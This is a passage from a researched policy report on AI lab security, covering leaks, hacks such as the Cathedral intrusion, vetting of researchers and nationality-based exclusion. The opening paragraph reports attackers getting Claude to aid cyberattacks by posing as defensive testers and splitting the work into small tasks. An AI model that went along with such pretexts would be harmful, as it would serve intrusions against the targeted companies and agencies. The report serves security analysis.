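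Chance also affects which hacks become known. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* describes a campaign that Anthropic says it detected in September 2025. Anthropic believes the Chinese state probably sponsored the attackers, who used Claude against roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and broke the attack into small tasks to hide its purpose. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers used its own product, and would not have seen it if they had run a model on their own computers.

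Many leaks through people also go unrecorded. Nobody prosecutes a researcher for explaining too much in conversation, and usually neither the researcher nor the lab knows that anything has gone wrong. We don't know whether these leaks outnumber the unrecorded hacks, and present evidence doesn't show that people are the most likely cause of loss for any kind of asset.

### Losing secrets without a disloyal employee

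The best argument against the claim is that labs keep exposing their own information without any spying or persuasion. Anthropic did so twice within days in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) discovered that the company had stored thousands of internal files, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model called Mythos, on a system that anyone could reach. Anthropic then shipped a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, containing about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of internal source code. The Spokesman-Review quotes the company as calling this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

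Half a million lines of code leaked without anyone stealing them. Some of the code may well have been valuable, because RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight includes scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

Such slips are common. Fortune reports that Apple, Google and Nintendo have all exposed internal material by accident, and that AI coding tools probably make the problem worse. RAND's 2024 report found that more than 11 per cent of reported data breaches in the United States involved organisations disclosing the data themselves. It also found 5.5 unprotected passwords or keys for every 1,000 changes that programmers save to GitHub, the code-hosting site.

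Supply-chain attacks bypass the lab's staff almost entirely. AI developers build on free software that strangers maintain, and an attacker who corrupts one component reaches everyone who installs it. At the end of December 2022, hackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models, with a malicious copy that extracted sensitive data from the machines it ran on. Vetting a lab's researchers would not have prevented this. RAND's experts rated such software attacks as highly feasible for attackers at every level, whereas tampering with hardware is much harder for an amateur.

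AI is also making software flaws easier to find. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards the highest level of security for AI labs, told a conference that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the world's computing relies on. She said people had considered this a relatively high bar for a model (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). Mythos has since gone further. A US official told the Associated Press, in a report that SecurityWeek carried, that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours during a test with intelligence agencies. The official added that this did not mean the model could have exploited them in that time.

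If technical attacks keep getting cheaper while the price of bribing a researcher stays the same, systems may become easier to exploit than people. But defenders can use the same AI models to find and repair flaws first, and Gekker and colleagues note that AI also helps attackers deceive people on a large scale. A lab that updates its software slowly would probably be hurt most by a shift towards technical attacks.

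### The Cathedral intrusion

The Cathedral case is the most relevant test so far, because Cathedral tried more than one way in. Cathedral is a young company whose founders came from DOGE, the former US government cost-cutting office. It examined Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's programme of paying outside researchers to report security flaws.

Researchers at the startup Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then tried business software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales and administration. Cathedral's AI agents found a way through it in less than 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and messages in Slack, the company's internal chat. Some of those messages discussed advanced AI models, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

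Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but called it limited. In TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the company says the intruders reached some sales, personnel and IT systems, as well as contact details and basic account records for certain customers and partners. It says that they did not reach source code or weights, that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off their access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and reconnected the affected services only after the suppliers confirmed the fixes.

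According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the episode's consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. It sees the case as proof that weaknesses in ordinary office software can compromise even the most advanced organisations.

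Both had money at stake. Cathedral sells cyber security and had recently signed contracts with three federal agencies. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He thought they revealed a gap in how Anthropic handled outside software suppliers, and that Anthropic could have done better, though the whole industry struggles with the same problem.

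A senior official in the Trump administration argued that if a new company could do this, Chinese organisations would have little difficulty. That seems right for the systems that Cathedral entered. But those organisations might not be able to take the weights as easily, because the attempt on Anthropic's own software failed. The 12 hours also don't include the days of failure that came first.

The case is evidence against the claim that people are always the easiest way to get a lab's know-how. As far as the published accounts show, Cathedral didn't bribe or trick anyone, yet it could read researchers' messages to each other about frontier models. A hacker who can read a chat message describing a training method can learn the method without befriending the person who wrote it.

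Technical and human attacks can also make each other easier. Salary data and job offers, for example, would help a foreign intelligence service or a rival work out which employees might feel underpaid or be ready to leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that real operations usually combine several routes, so asking which is weakest can be slightly artificial.

### Know-how and weights

The claim that people are the weakest point is strong for know-how, mainly because the problem is so hard to fix. Anthropic's suppliers could repair their software, and Anthropic could then reconnect it. Training and need-to-know rules reduce the risk that a researcher who likes talking about work will reveal a valuable method, but they cannot remove it.

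The number of people involved makes this worse. If each person with access had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, and they made their decisions independently, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 2 per cent with 20 people and about 39 per cent with 500. Hundreds of people may well understand a widely used training method, whereas a lab can restrict the weights file to a few dozen. The leak rate here is invented, and a real attacker would look for the most vulnerable person rather than pick one at random, but the risk would still grow with the number of people.

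For weights, whether people are the weakest point depends on how good the lab's technical defences are. In the lab where 20 people can reach the file, the yearly risk from insiders is about 2 per cent. If hackers have a 10 per cent chance of stealing the file in the same year, the network is the weak point, and stricter vetting would barely change the total risk. If the lab then improves its systems until the hackers' chance is 0.5 per cent, people become the weak point, even though the risk from insiders is still about 2 per cent.

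Most labs may still be nearer to the first situation. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier labs were finishing security level 2 and moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of level 4. RAND does not expect level 3 defences to stop a state's routine operations, so a capable state may be able to steal the weights from such a lab over the network without recruiting anyone. Both the labs' security and the tools for attacking it have probably improved since then.

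People are also not the only risk to model weights that is slow to fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. By comparison, a lab needs only an afternoon to shorten the list of people who can access its weights.

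## Checking visitors, recruits and partner institutions before they join

A lab can also reduce the risk from people by checking them before they join. Turning down an applicant is awkward, but easier than removing a colleague who already knows how the lab trains its models. A fairly natural order is to work out what the newcomer would have access to, ask about their ties and obligations, verify the answers, look at the institution or funder behind them, and then decide whether to accept them and on what terms.

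### Starting with the job

Suppose three visitors come from the same foreign university. One will help build a public test of mathematical ability, another will question an unreleased model through a chat window, and the third will join the team that selects training data. The lab intends to publish almost everything the test builder will see. Within weeks, the visitor on the data team may learn a method that stays valuable for years. Asking every visitor the same forty questions would waste time on the test builder and probably would not be enough for the visitor on the data team.

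A lab should write down what a post gives access to before it looks at who has applied. Some American funders also consider the subject of the work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), the Department of Energy weighs concerns about a person or partner against the technology involved. The National Science Foundation planned to begin its security reviews with quantum research, and to do them only after scientific review.

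### What to ask

The American disclosure rules are a useful list of questions even for labs they do not bind. NSPM-33 left the details to later guidance, and the National Science and Technology Council's *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* (2022) sets them out by role. Anyone who leads or has a senior role in a federally funded project must disclose their employers and affiliations, their other posts (including unpaid ones), any part in a foreign government's talent recruitment programme, and all current and pending research support. Government scientists and the officials who manage grants must do the same. People who review proposals or sit on advisory panels do not have to list their research support.

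Support means more than money. Free laboratory space, equipment and staff all count, because a researcher who accepts them may owe something in return.

Governments use talent recruitment programmes to attract researchers in fields they want to build up. Many are ordinary fellowships and exchanges, but others use contracts that oblige researchers to do things their main employer does not know about. American law bars anyone in a "malign" programme from working on federally funded research. The Pentagon's list names only five programmes that threaten national security, and the Congressional Research Service notes that China renamed its Thousand Talents Program after US policies targeted it. A lab would therefore do better to check what a researcher's contract requires than to look up the programme's name.

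The disclosure rules also have gaps. They generally exempt finished grants, honoraria and unconditional gifts, as well as most students. Suppose a doctoral student's scholarship from a foreign defence ministry ended in June, and the student joins an American project in September. The student would normally file no disclosure. The host is a partial safeguard, since a senior researcher's disclosures include visiting scholars, students and postdocs whom another organisation pays, but this scholarship would not appear there because it has ended.

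A lab that sets its own questions can close this gap by asking about the past five years. It should also ask who pays the visitor's salary during the visit, whether and by when they must return to their home institution, whether they have to send progress reports, and who owns what they write. A scholarship that requires a monthly report to a ministry is a problem even if the visitor is honest, because they have promised to pass on what they learn. The lab can ask to see the contract. Under the American guidance, a confidentiality clause does not excuse a researcher from disclosing a talent programme contract to an agency or university that requests it.

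Someone then has to assess the answers. The Congressional Research Service found that the stated purpose of the standard federal forms is to judge whether researchers are qualified and have enough time for the work, with no mention of looking for security weaknesses. In practice, agencies seem to concentrate on catching omissions, so forgetting to declare a harmless position could cause more trouble than declaring a dangerous one.

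### What verification can show

| Check | What it can reveal | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents and a live interview | Whether the applicant is the person in the CV and can do the work | Whom the applicant answers to |
| Disclosure form | Ties the applicant admits; a false answer gives grounds for action later | Ties the applicant hides, or that no question covers |
| Publication record | Past employers, co-authors and funders | Unpublished work, recent changes, and what a co-author actually did |
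| Lists of restricted organisations | A tie to a body that some government already distrusts | New, renamed or unlisted bodies |
| A call to the home institution | Whether the leave, pay and duty to return are as described | Anything the institution would rather hide |
| Ownership and funding records | Who controls a partner and pays for it | Informal promises and pressure |

Most of these checks take more staff time than organisations give them. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had two overseers for 27,000 academic research awards. If both had spent a full working year of 1,700 hours on nothing else, they would have had under eight minutes per award. About 80 per cent of the Air Force transactions that inspectors sampled lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships. The Pentagon's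 answer is automated screening. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who campaigns for tighter safeguards, thinks software is suitable for comparing the names on a form with a blacklist, but he says people still have to inspect the results because a computer cannot recognise every harmful tie.

Even comparing names is difficult. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, has recorded almost 200,000 ways of writing the name and address of the University of British Columbia. In *When affiliation errors become a research security problem*, OpenAlex staff describe checking about 2.5 million such strings, which their software had linked to 192 organisations on government watch lists. They found that 6,191 were linked to the wrong organisation. For example, the software had matched the "System Equipments Div." of a Japanese engineering company to a Chinese entity under US export restrictions.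 Only about one string in 400 was wrong, but any of these errors could delay a grant or start an inquiry into a relationship that never existed. The software also misses real links. If a listed organisation is absent from the registry it uses, a researcher who worked there for ten years will produce no match.

In October 2026 Digital Science, a research technology company, published a study by Xueying Han of how common these ties are. Han examined more than three million papers from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged US federal funding, covering about 1.9 million researchers with American affiliations. She compared their affiliations with lists of restricted entities kept by the United States and its allies. Of the researchers linked to both a restricted entity and an American institution, 48.2 per cent held the American affiliation for 24 months or less. Han counted 14,549 researchers with short-term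 affiliations over the ten years. If these are the same people as the 48.2 per cent, about 30,200 researchers had both kinds of tie, or 1.6 per cent of the 1.9 million.

Han worries that official records usually list a visitor under the American host, so the disclosure process may miss where they were before. The exemption for finished grants makes this weakness worse. But a link to a restricted university does not prove wrongdoing, since these universities employ historians as well as missile engineers. Visits and postdoctoral posts are also short by design, so without the same figure for visitors who have no restricted ties, we cannot conclude from the 48.2 per cent figure that short stays are especially risky. The study also found that the share of federally supported papers with a restricted affiliation fell by 30 per cent between 2018 and 2025.

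Digital Science has a commercial interest in the subject. Its sales page, *Strengthen research security*, offers screening of researchers for links to flagged institutions. That interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Han argues for checks that match the sensitivity of the work, not for a general tightening. Han also proposes cooling-off periods where the risk justifies them. For instance, an applicant who had just left a restricted laboratory might wait a year before joining a sensitive project.

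### Placed candidates

Candidate placement means getting a person hired or invited so that they can pass on secrets from the inside. The sponsor, which may be a government or a rival company, can make an arrangement with a good researcher before they apply, instead of inventing a false identity. The applicant's degrees and papers are then real, and the referees are sincere. The only false answer on the form is the one about obligations to others, and the only evidence against it may be a conversation that nobody wrote down.

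Document checks therefore work best against clumsy placements. When a placement is better prepared, the lab may learn more from how the application came about than from the CV. A partner may insist on one named person for one team, or offer a fully paid visitor whom nobody requested. An applicant may be vague about who is paying, or agree to one project and start asking about another before they arrive. All of this can have innocent explanations. Professors often push their favourite students, and a student may not know which ministry funds the scholarship.

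The lab can make it harder for a partner to place someone, without deciding who is lying, by choosing the people and their teams itself. Suppose a partner has an arrangement with one of its students and wants that student on one specific team out of the lab's four. If the partner has to nominate five people, and the lab picks one at random and assigns them to a random team, the plan has a one in 20 chance of working. A real lab would choose on merit, which raises the odds for a strong candidate, and a determined sponsor might have arrangements with all five. Even so, the partner can no longer count on getting a particular person onto a particular team.

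### Partners, funders and leverage

A funder can gain influence over a lab without placing anyone in it. Suppose a foreign foundation gives $200,000 a year to a research group with a budget of $500,000. In the second year the foundation asks for early drafts, and in the third it suggests a visiting student. The foundation hasn't threatened anything, but the head of the group knows that refusing could mean losing the funding for two of the group's five salaries.

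Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* reports that a shortage of money sometimes leads British academics to accept funds from dubious sources, or better-paid posts at organisations that then exploit their expertise. An investor can gain similar leverage over a company by holding a board seat, having a contractual right to regular information, or threatening to sit out the next funding round.

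National Law Review's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities* explains that American universities must report gifts and contracts from a foreign source that total $250,000 or more in a calendar year. EdexLive's *US flags $900 million in university funding from countries of concern* puts this funding at about $9 billion in the year to July 2026, a tenth of it from countries including China, Russia and North Korea. The threshold is based on the amount given, but a funder's leverage depends on how badly the recipient needs the money. The $200,000 in the example falls below the threshold but pays for 40 per cent of the group, whereas a large university could lose $2 million with little effect.

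Before accepting a partner or funder, a lab should find out who owns the organization, who sits on its board and what it has asked of others. The agreement can state that the funder has no say in appointments and sees results when everyone else does. The lab should also consider whether it could refuse a request from the funder and survive losing the money, because the agreement won't protect it much if it couldn't.

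American authorities increasingly go further and press universities to end relationships. Federal law restricts research funding for anyone who receives support from an entity on a Pentagon list of problematic foreign institutions, according to AAU, an association of leading research universities. In October 2026 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced that audits at 30 universities had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", some of them precautionary and against bodies that were not on the list. The official release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, presents this as a success. The results show that universities will drop partners when their funding is at stake, but not how many of those partners had done any harm.

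### The British system

Britain relies more on advice. The government's agencies for protective security and cyber security, NPSA and NCSC, publish *Trusted Research*, guidance for academics, university staff and funders. It includes short videos based on real events at British universities. Universities can also consult the Research Collaboration Advice Team, which the UK government describes as voluntary and not an enforcement body. A research office might ask the team whether a proposed joint project needs an export licence, or how to limit what a partner receives.

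The team is small for the job. By March 2026 it had 19 staff, 13 of them advisers, and had dealt with more than 155 institutions, or about 12 per adviser, and over 500 cases, according to the UK government's progress report *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). Artificial intelligence is among the topics it advises on most. Universities themselves raised most of the cases that needed tailored advice, so the system depends on someone at the university noticing that they need advice.

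The compulsory check is visa clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Many foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they start, though nationals of the EU, the United States and several other countries are exempt. Applicants give details of their studies, jobs, publications, research plans and sponsorship, and name two referees, according to the University of Huddersfield's *I’m already in the UK as a researcher*. The scheme also covers visiting researchers, and the University of Wolverhampton's *ATAS Certificate Requirements* lists computer science among the subjects.

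A certificate gives an AI lab only limited assurance. The scheme exists to keep knowledge from being used in advanced conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, according to the UK government's *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS*. The officials who review applications may not be concerned with someone who wants to obtain a training method for a commercial rival. The scheme also applies only to employers with a licence to sponsor students, according to the UK government's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*, so it probably doesn't cover most private AI companies.

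The most detailed criticism of the British system as it applies to AI is *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem* (2025), a report led by the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) with co-authors at Cardiff University. The report found that academics have to judge for themselves how someone might misuse early-stage work, and do slow checks on foreign partners without a clear view of current threats. So many government departments are involved that even a willing researcher may not know whom to ask. Journals add to the problem because they often reject papers whose authors withhold data and code.

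Several of its 13 recommendations would make checks quicker or better informed. The government would regularly tell universities which foreign institutions it considers high-risk and give the advice team more money. The security agency would declassify case studies of threats it had stopped, according to Say's *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research*. Universities would have to train new staff and research students in security to receive grant funding. AI journals would adopt a standard pre-publication risk assessment.

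CETaS also wants a shared repository of due diligence, so that universities don't each have to investigate the same foreign institute. If 40 universities each spend a day on one institute, a shared file could save most of those 40 days. But a mistake in the file would affect all 40 universities, so the repository would need dates, sources and a way for the institute to object.

CETaS explains the incentives well. Its request for published cases also points to a weakness across the field, where academics are asked to guard against events they have rarely seen described.

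### Four real alarms among 254

Screening large numbers of people produces errors that better software can reduce but not eliminate. Suppose 5,000 people apply to a lab over several years and five are hostile. Screening catches 80 per cent of the hostile applicants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. These numbers are assumptions, and generous ones for a check that relies on forms and databases.

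| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Not hostile | About 250 | About 4,745 | 4,995 |
| Total | About 254 | About 4,746 | 5,000 |

Only about one in 63 flagged people is an agent. A lab that rejected everyone with a flag would turn away 250 innocent people to stop four agents, and would still admit the fifth agent. Investigating each flag for six hours would take about 1,500 hours, most of a year's work for one person.

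The screening still has some value. About 16 in 1,000 flagged applicants are hostile, compared with one in 1,000 applicants overall. A flag therefore justifies a closer look, but it is a very weak reason to refuse someone a job.

The result depends heavily on how many applicants are hostile. If 50 were hostile instead of five, about one in seven flagged applicants would be hostile. Nobody knows the true number. The Congressional Research Service cites evidence of fewer than ten documented espionage incidents involving American universities between 2000 and 2020. That count excludes any undetected cases, but it is no evidence that a large share of applicants are spies.

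A larger share of the lab's flags will be correct if it checks only shortlisted applicants, instead of also checking thousands of people it was never going to admit. Suppose the shortlist has 200 people, including three of the five hostile applicants. The same check then flags two or three of the hostile applicants and about ten harmless ones, so roughly one flag in five is correct.

A second review of the original 254 flags also helps. If it is as accurate as the first screening and makes its mistakes independently, it leaves about three true alarms and 12 false ones. But on average it clears one of the four flagged agents, so the lab admits about two in total. If the reviewer consults the same faulty database, the mistakes are not independent and the second review helps much less.

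### What a flag should lead to

Most flags are wrong, so a flag should start an inquiry. Someone should first check the original paper or form, because the match may be a software error. If the tie is real, they should ask the applicant when it began and ended, what it involved, and whether any obligations remain. A person who knows the field should judge the answers, because co-authors may have spent three years in the same laboratory or only shared one dataset.

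American practice shows what happens when an organisation skips these steps. In *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), a university compliance expert complains that the National Institutes of Health treats a foreign co-author as evidence of foreign involvement "without looking further". The agency reportedly asked some research centres to promise that their authors would not work with those colleagues again. The China Initiative did far more harm. Under it, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists, and nearly all the charges were later dropped. In about 30 per cent of its 77 cases, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese partners or funding. Military Times reports that the rules often had not required them to disclose these ties, and that some of the ties did not exist.

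If the inquiry doesn't resolve the concern, the lab can still accept the person on conditions. Caltech lists conditions that American funders have imposed, including reports on all foreign travel by senior staff, limits on sharing unpublished results, and an end to outside funding from countries of concern. An AI lab can also change the job. The applicant for the data team could spend the first six months on the public test, and the home institution could confirm in writing that it expects no reports on the work.

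Refusal makes sense when the post is sensitive, the applicant has a real and current obligation to someone else, and neither can change. A deliberate lie on the form may also justify refusal, but the lab should be sure it was deliberate, because the questions confuse honest people too. Before the decision is final, the lab should tell the applicant what it found and let them correct it. It can do this without revealing its sources, for example by asking whether the applicant worked at a particular institution in 2023.

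### The criticism that checks become form-filling

Many academics think these checks mainly create paperwork. In Times Higher Education's *Academics’ time increasingly taken up with research security* (2024), 58 per cent of 380 academics and university staff expected to spend more time on research security in five years. A 2022 survey of 26 American institutions, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, projected that the disclosure rules would cost a smaller institution over $100,000 in the first year, and a mid-sized or large one over $400,000.

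*Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability* (2026) warns that the rules are changing quickly and sometimes conflict, which makes researchers more likely to leave something out of their disclosure forms. If so, the forms cause some of the omissions that agencies now look for. A planted candidate also has good reason to fill in the forms carefully.

Defenders can reply that a form is useful even when it fails to catch a liar. The liar can no longer claim that nobody asked, and the lab or the government has grounds to act when the lie is discovered. The form also makes honest people notice obligations they had never thought of as a problem. Better design can reduce the burden. The National Science and Technology Council wants researchers to keep one online profile, linked to a permanent personal number, and send it to every agency instead of retyping the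 same answers.

The British advice team's surveys offer some evidence that universities are doing more than filling in forms. Institutions reported more confidence and more formal policies in 2025 than in 2023. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the universities were assessing themselves and a new policy may not change what they do.

Better evidence would measure results. A workshop reported in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) discussed what data funders could collect, including where researchers go after their funding ends. A single lab could start by counting how often in the past two years an applicant's answer on the form led to a phone call, a different project or a refusal. A count of zero after several hundred visitors would mean either that all of them were harmless or that nobody is reading the answers.

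## Exclusion by nationality or vetting person by person

Vetting applicants one at a time is slow and misses some people it should catch. Some American politicians therefore want to bar citizens of China and a few other countries from sensitive laboratories, whatever their record. Their opponents would keep vetting individuals, with the closest checks on those who will have access to the most sensitive work.

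The argument over whether to exclude people by nationality or vet them individually began with the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from nuclear weapons design to open particle physics. It spread to AI companies in 2026.

### The senators' case

In January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, to keep Chinese nationals away from every national laboratory's sites, information and technology. They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses the laboratories to speed up American AI. Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026) prints their letter in full.

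The senators gave three reasons why vetting would not be enough. More Chinese nationals arrive than the department's counterintelligence office can check. China's government hides its ties to researchers, so the checks are likely to miss them. And even a scientist with no such ties may later have to hand over what they have learned, because the regime can compel people "in one way or another".

The letter does not describe the pressure. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper relaying a report by The Epoch Times, adds overseas intimidation to the senators' case. In another familiar method, officials visit a scientist's parents in China. The scientist may have joined the lab in good faith, and no earlier check could have found a threat that nobody had yet made.

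In June, Senator Mike Lee (2026) and Cotton wrote to Wright again, adding the argument that China's National Intelligence Law requires every Chinese citizen, wherever they live, to cooperate with the intelligence services on demand. Article 7 of the 2017 law requires citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, but it does not mention citizens abroad, so applying it to them is the senators' interpretation. The wording may not matter much, since a government that can threaten people's families can coerce them without a law.

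The June letter also gave the department's figures for Chinese nationals at the laboratories in fiscal 2025.

| Kind of access | Chinese nationals, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| Short-term visits | About 1,900 |
| Long-term research assignments | About 1,300 |
| Formal employment | About 2,100 |
| Use of shared research facilities, in person or remotely | More than 5,000 times |

The last row counts uses, so a scientist who booked time on an X-ray source ten times would appear ten times. Visits and assignments together come to about 3,200, which matches the number of approvals in the January letter for fiscal 2024. If both letters use the same counting method, the senators are right that the department has not cut access much. But these numbers measure how many people could take something, and neither letter includes an estimate of how many did.

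Of the senators' three reasons, the shortage of vetting staff is the easiest to fix. If a thorough check took 20 hours, which is a guess, checking 3,200 people would take 64,000 hours, about a year's work for 38 full-time staff. A department with 17 laboratories could afford that. Hidden ties are harder to deal with, and more staff would not reveal a threat that arises after the check.

### From three weapons laboratories to all seventeen

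Congress has chosen exclusion for the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) described the measure shortly before it passed. From April 2025, the law barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The Energy Secretary can waive the ban for an individual, and US permanent residents (green-card holders) are exempt. Marco Rubio, then a senator, had proposed a similar rule for all Energy Department laboratories, but Congress did not adopt it.

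In *Protecting American Innovation* (Ison, 2026), Jeremy Ison, a senior official in the department's science office, told a House committee that the department had reviewed everyone the law covered at the three laboratories. It had revoked access for all but three people, who received waivers.

The U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), or GATE Act, would extend exclusion to all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the list. Cotton and five other Republican senators introduced the bill in March 2025. It would cover both short visits and stays of more than 30 days and end access that people already have, but it would exempt green-card holders. To grant a waiver, the Energy Secretary would have to consult the department's counterintelligence chief and a senior FBI official, and certify that the benefits of admitting the person outweigh the security and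 economic risks. Six congressional committees would then receive the reasons within 30 days.

This is formally still a kind of individual vetting, in which each person is refused unless the Energy Secretary grants a waiver, but it would probably exclude nearly everyone. To keep even a tenth of the 3,200 visitors and assignees, the Secretary would have to sign 320 waivers a year, more than one every working day.

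The exemption for green-card holders fits poorly with the senators' reasons. The National Intelligence Law applies to Chinese citizens with green cards as much as to Chinese visitors, and their parents may also live in China. A supporter of the bill could reply that someone who has settled in America has more to lose by helping Beijing, which is probably true on average. But a supporter who argues this accepts that personal circumstances can outweigh nationality, which is what the bill's opponents believe.

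In June 2026, Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking the bill, according to Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). In August, the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) reported that Representative Pat Harrigan was leading a House version, and predicted support from both parties. The bill's prospects have since worsened. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups 'Urge' Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*, and unfinished bills expire when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

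### NIST's unwritten limit

Early in 2026, the standards agency NIST began restricting foreign researchers without publishing a rule. James Kushmerick, who runs one of its laboratories, confirmed at a staff meeting on 4 February that non-citizens could stay for only three years, including time they had already spent there, according to researchers quoted in Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). Reviews would start in late March with people from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and would reach Australians, Britons, Canadians and New Zealanders by the end of the year. Staff understood that even green-card holders were covered, so the policy was much broader than the GATE Act.

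A doctoral project at NIST can take five to seven years, so a three-year limit would stop many students halfway. Some group leaders expected to lose eight or more people. One student described a tabletop experiment that a foreign colleague had built over several years, and expected it to stand idle for months or end up as spare parts.

A senior scientist told Physics Today that managers' instruction for essential jobs was to hire an American, have the foreign researcher train them, and then let the foreign researcher go. This makes little sense as a security measure, because the person who leaves still knows everything they knew before, and now has a grievance and needs a new employer.

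NIST soon retreated. Two Democrats on the House science committee demanded an explanation, and on 6 March the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, emailed staff that there was no ban on any country and no fixed limit on a researcher's stay. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), the local news outlet that broke the story, found that as of 12 March NIST had stopped shortening research agreements but had not restored those it had already shortened. Burkhardt also told staff in the email that a review of security rules was continuing, so restrictions could return.

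NIST's director said the exclusion policy did not exist, but some foreign researchers were leaving anyway. Icarus Quantum was leaving too, and its chief executive said the company would have to find fabrication facilities outside Colorado. NIST therefore suffered some of the losses that such a policy would cause.

### The case for judging individuals

American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. They also cite a survey of authors at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. A lab that refused all Chinese applicants would rule out a large share of the people able to do the work, many of whom would join its rivals.

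A nationality rule also does not stop citizens from selling secrets. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames, an American by birth, spied for Moscow for nine years. Khawam and Schnabel note that Chinese recruitment programmes have pursued leading AI researchers with no ties to China. If a Canadian or an American accepts such an offer and keeps working at the lab, a ban on Chinese nationals would not exclude them.

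Each side can cite a recent AI case. Linwei Ding, the convicted former Google engineer discussed earlier, is a Chinese national. But the OpenAI engineer whom federal agents arrested in October 2026 is a Saudi citizen with a green card, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Prosecutors allege that the engineer, who has pleaded not guilty, hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The GATE Act would not have covered this person, because Saudi Arabia is not on its list and it exempts green-card holders.

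Discrimination is the other main objection. American agencies have to carry out research security without discriminating by race, ethnicity or national origin. *Research Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, recommends that they assess whether their safeguards work. A company that banned Chinese nationals on its own initiative could also break employment law, which gives employers much more freedom to exclude people when a government rule requires it.

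Opponents of exclusion often cite the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. Most of its cases against scientists collapsed. In one, prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021 of hiding Chinese ties from the Energy Department, and dropped the case a year later. When the Justice Department closed the programme, it acknowledged a harmful perception that it treated people with family or ethnic ties to China differently.

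However, the programme complicates the case for individual vetting. Chen was an American citizen, so a ban on foreign nationals would not have applied to him. The prosecutors did examine people individually, but they went wrong because they treated ordinary academic contact with China as suspicious. A lab's vetting team could do the same. Military Times reports that some academics now fear a repeat of the programme using software.

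Exclusion might create some of the danger it is meant to prevent. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, considers the case of a researcher who loses a federal grant on security grounds. The researcher still has the idea, has reason to think it is good, and needs money from somewhere else. A rare unscrupulous researcher might offer the idea to a hostile government. This seems plausible for a few people, but the group gives no count of researchers who have done it.

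### Deemed exports and open research

American export law already treats people differently by nationality, though only for certain technology. Under the deemed export rule, explaining controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in a California lab counts as exporting it to China. The rule does not treat green-card holders as foreign persons.

Whether the lab needs a licence depends on the technology and the person's country. Khawam and Schnabel explain that exceptions let companies release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person and includes their CV, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides.

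Language models complicate this because they can produce controlled information that nobody at the lab has written down. Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model's safeguards by asking it how to make a chemical weapon. If the safeguards fail, the answer may contain controlled technology. If the evaluator is also a foreign national, the lab may have made a deemed export without knowing beforehand what the model would write.

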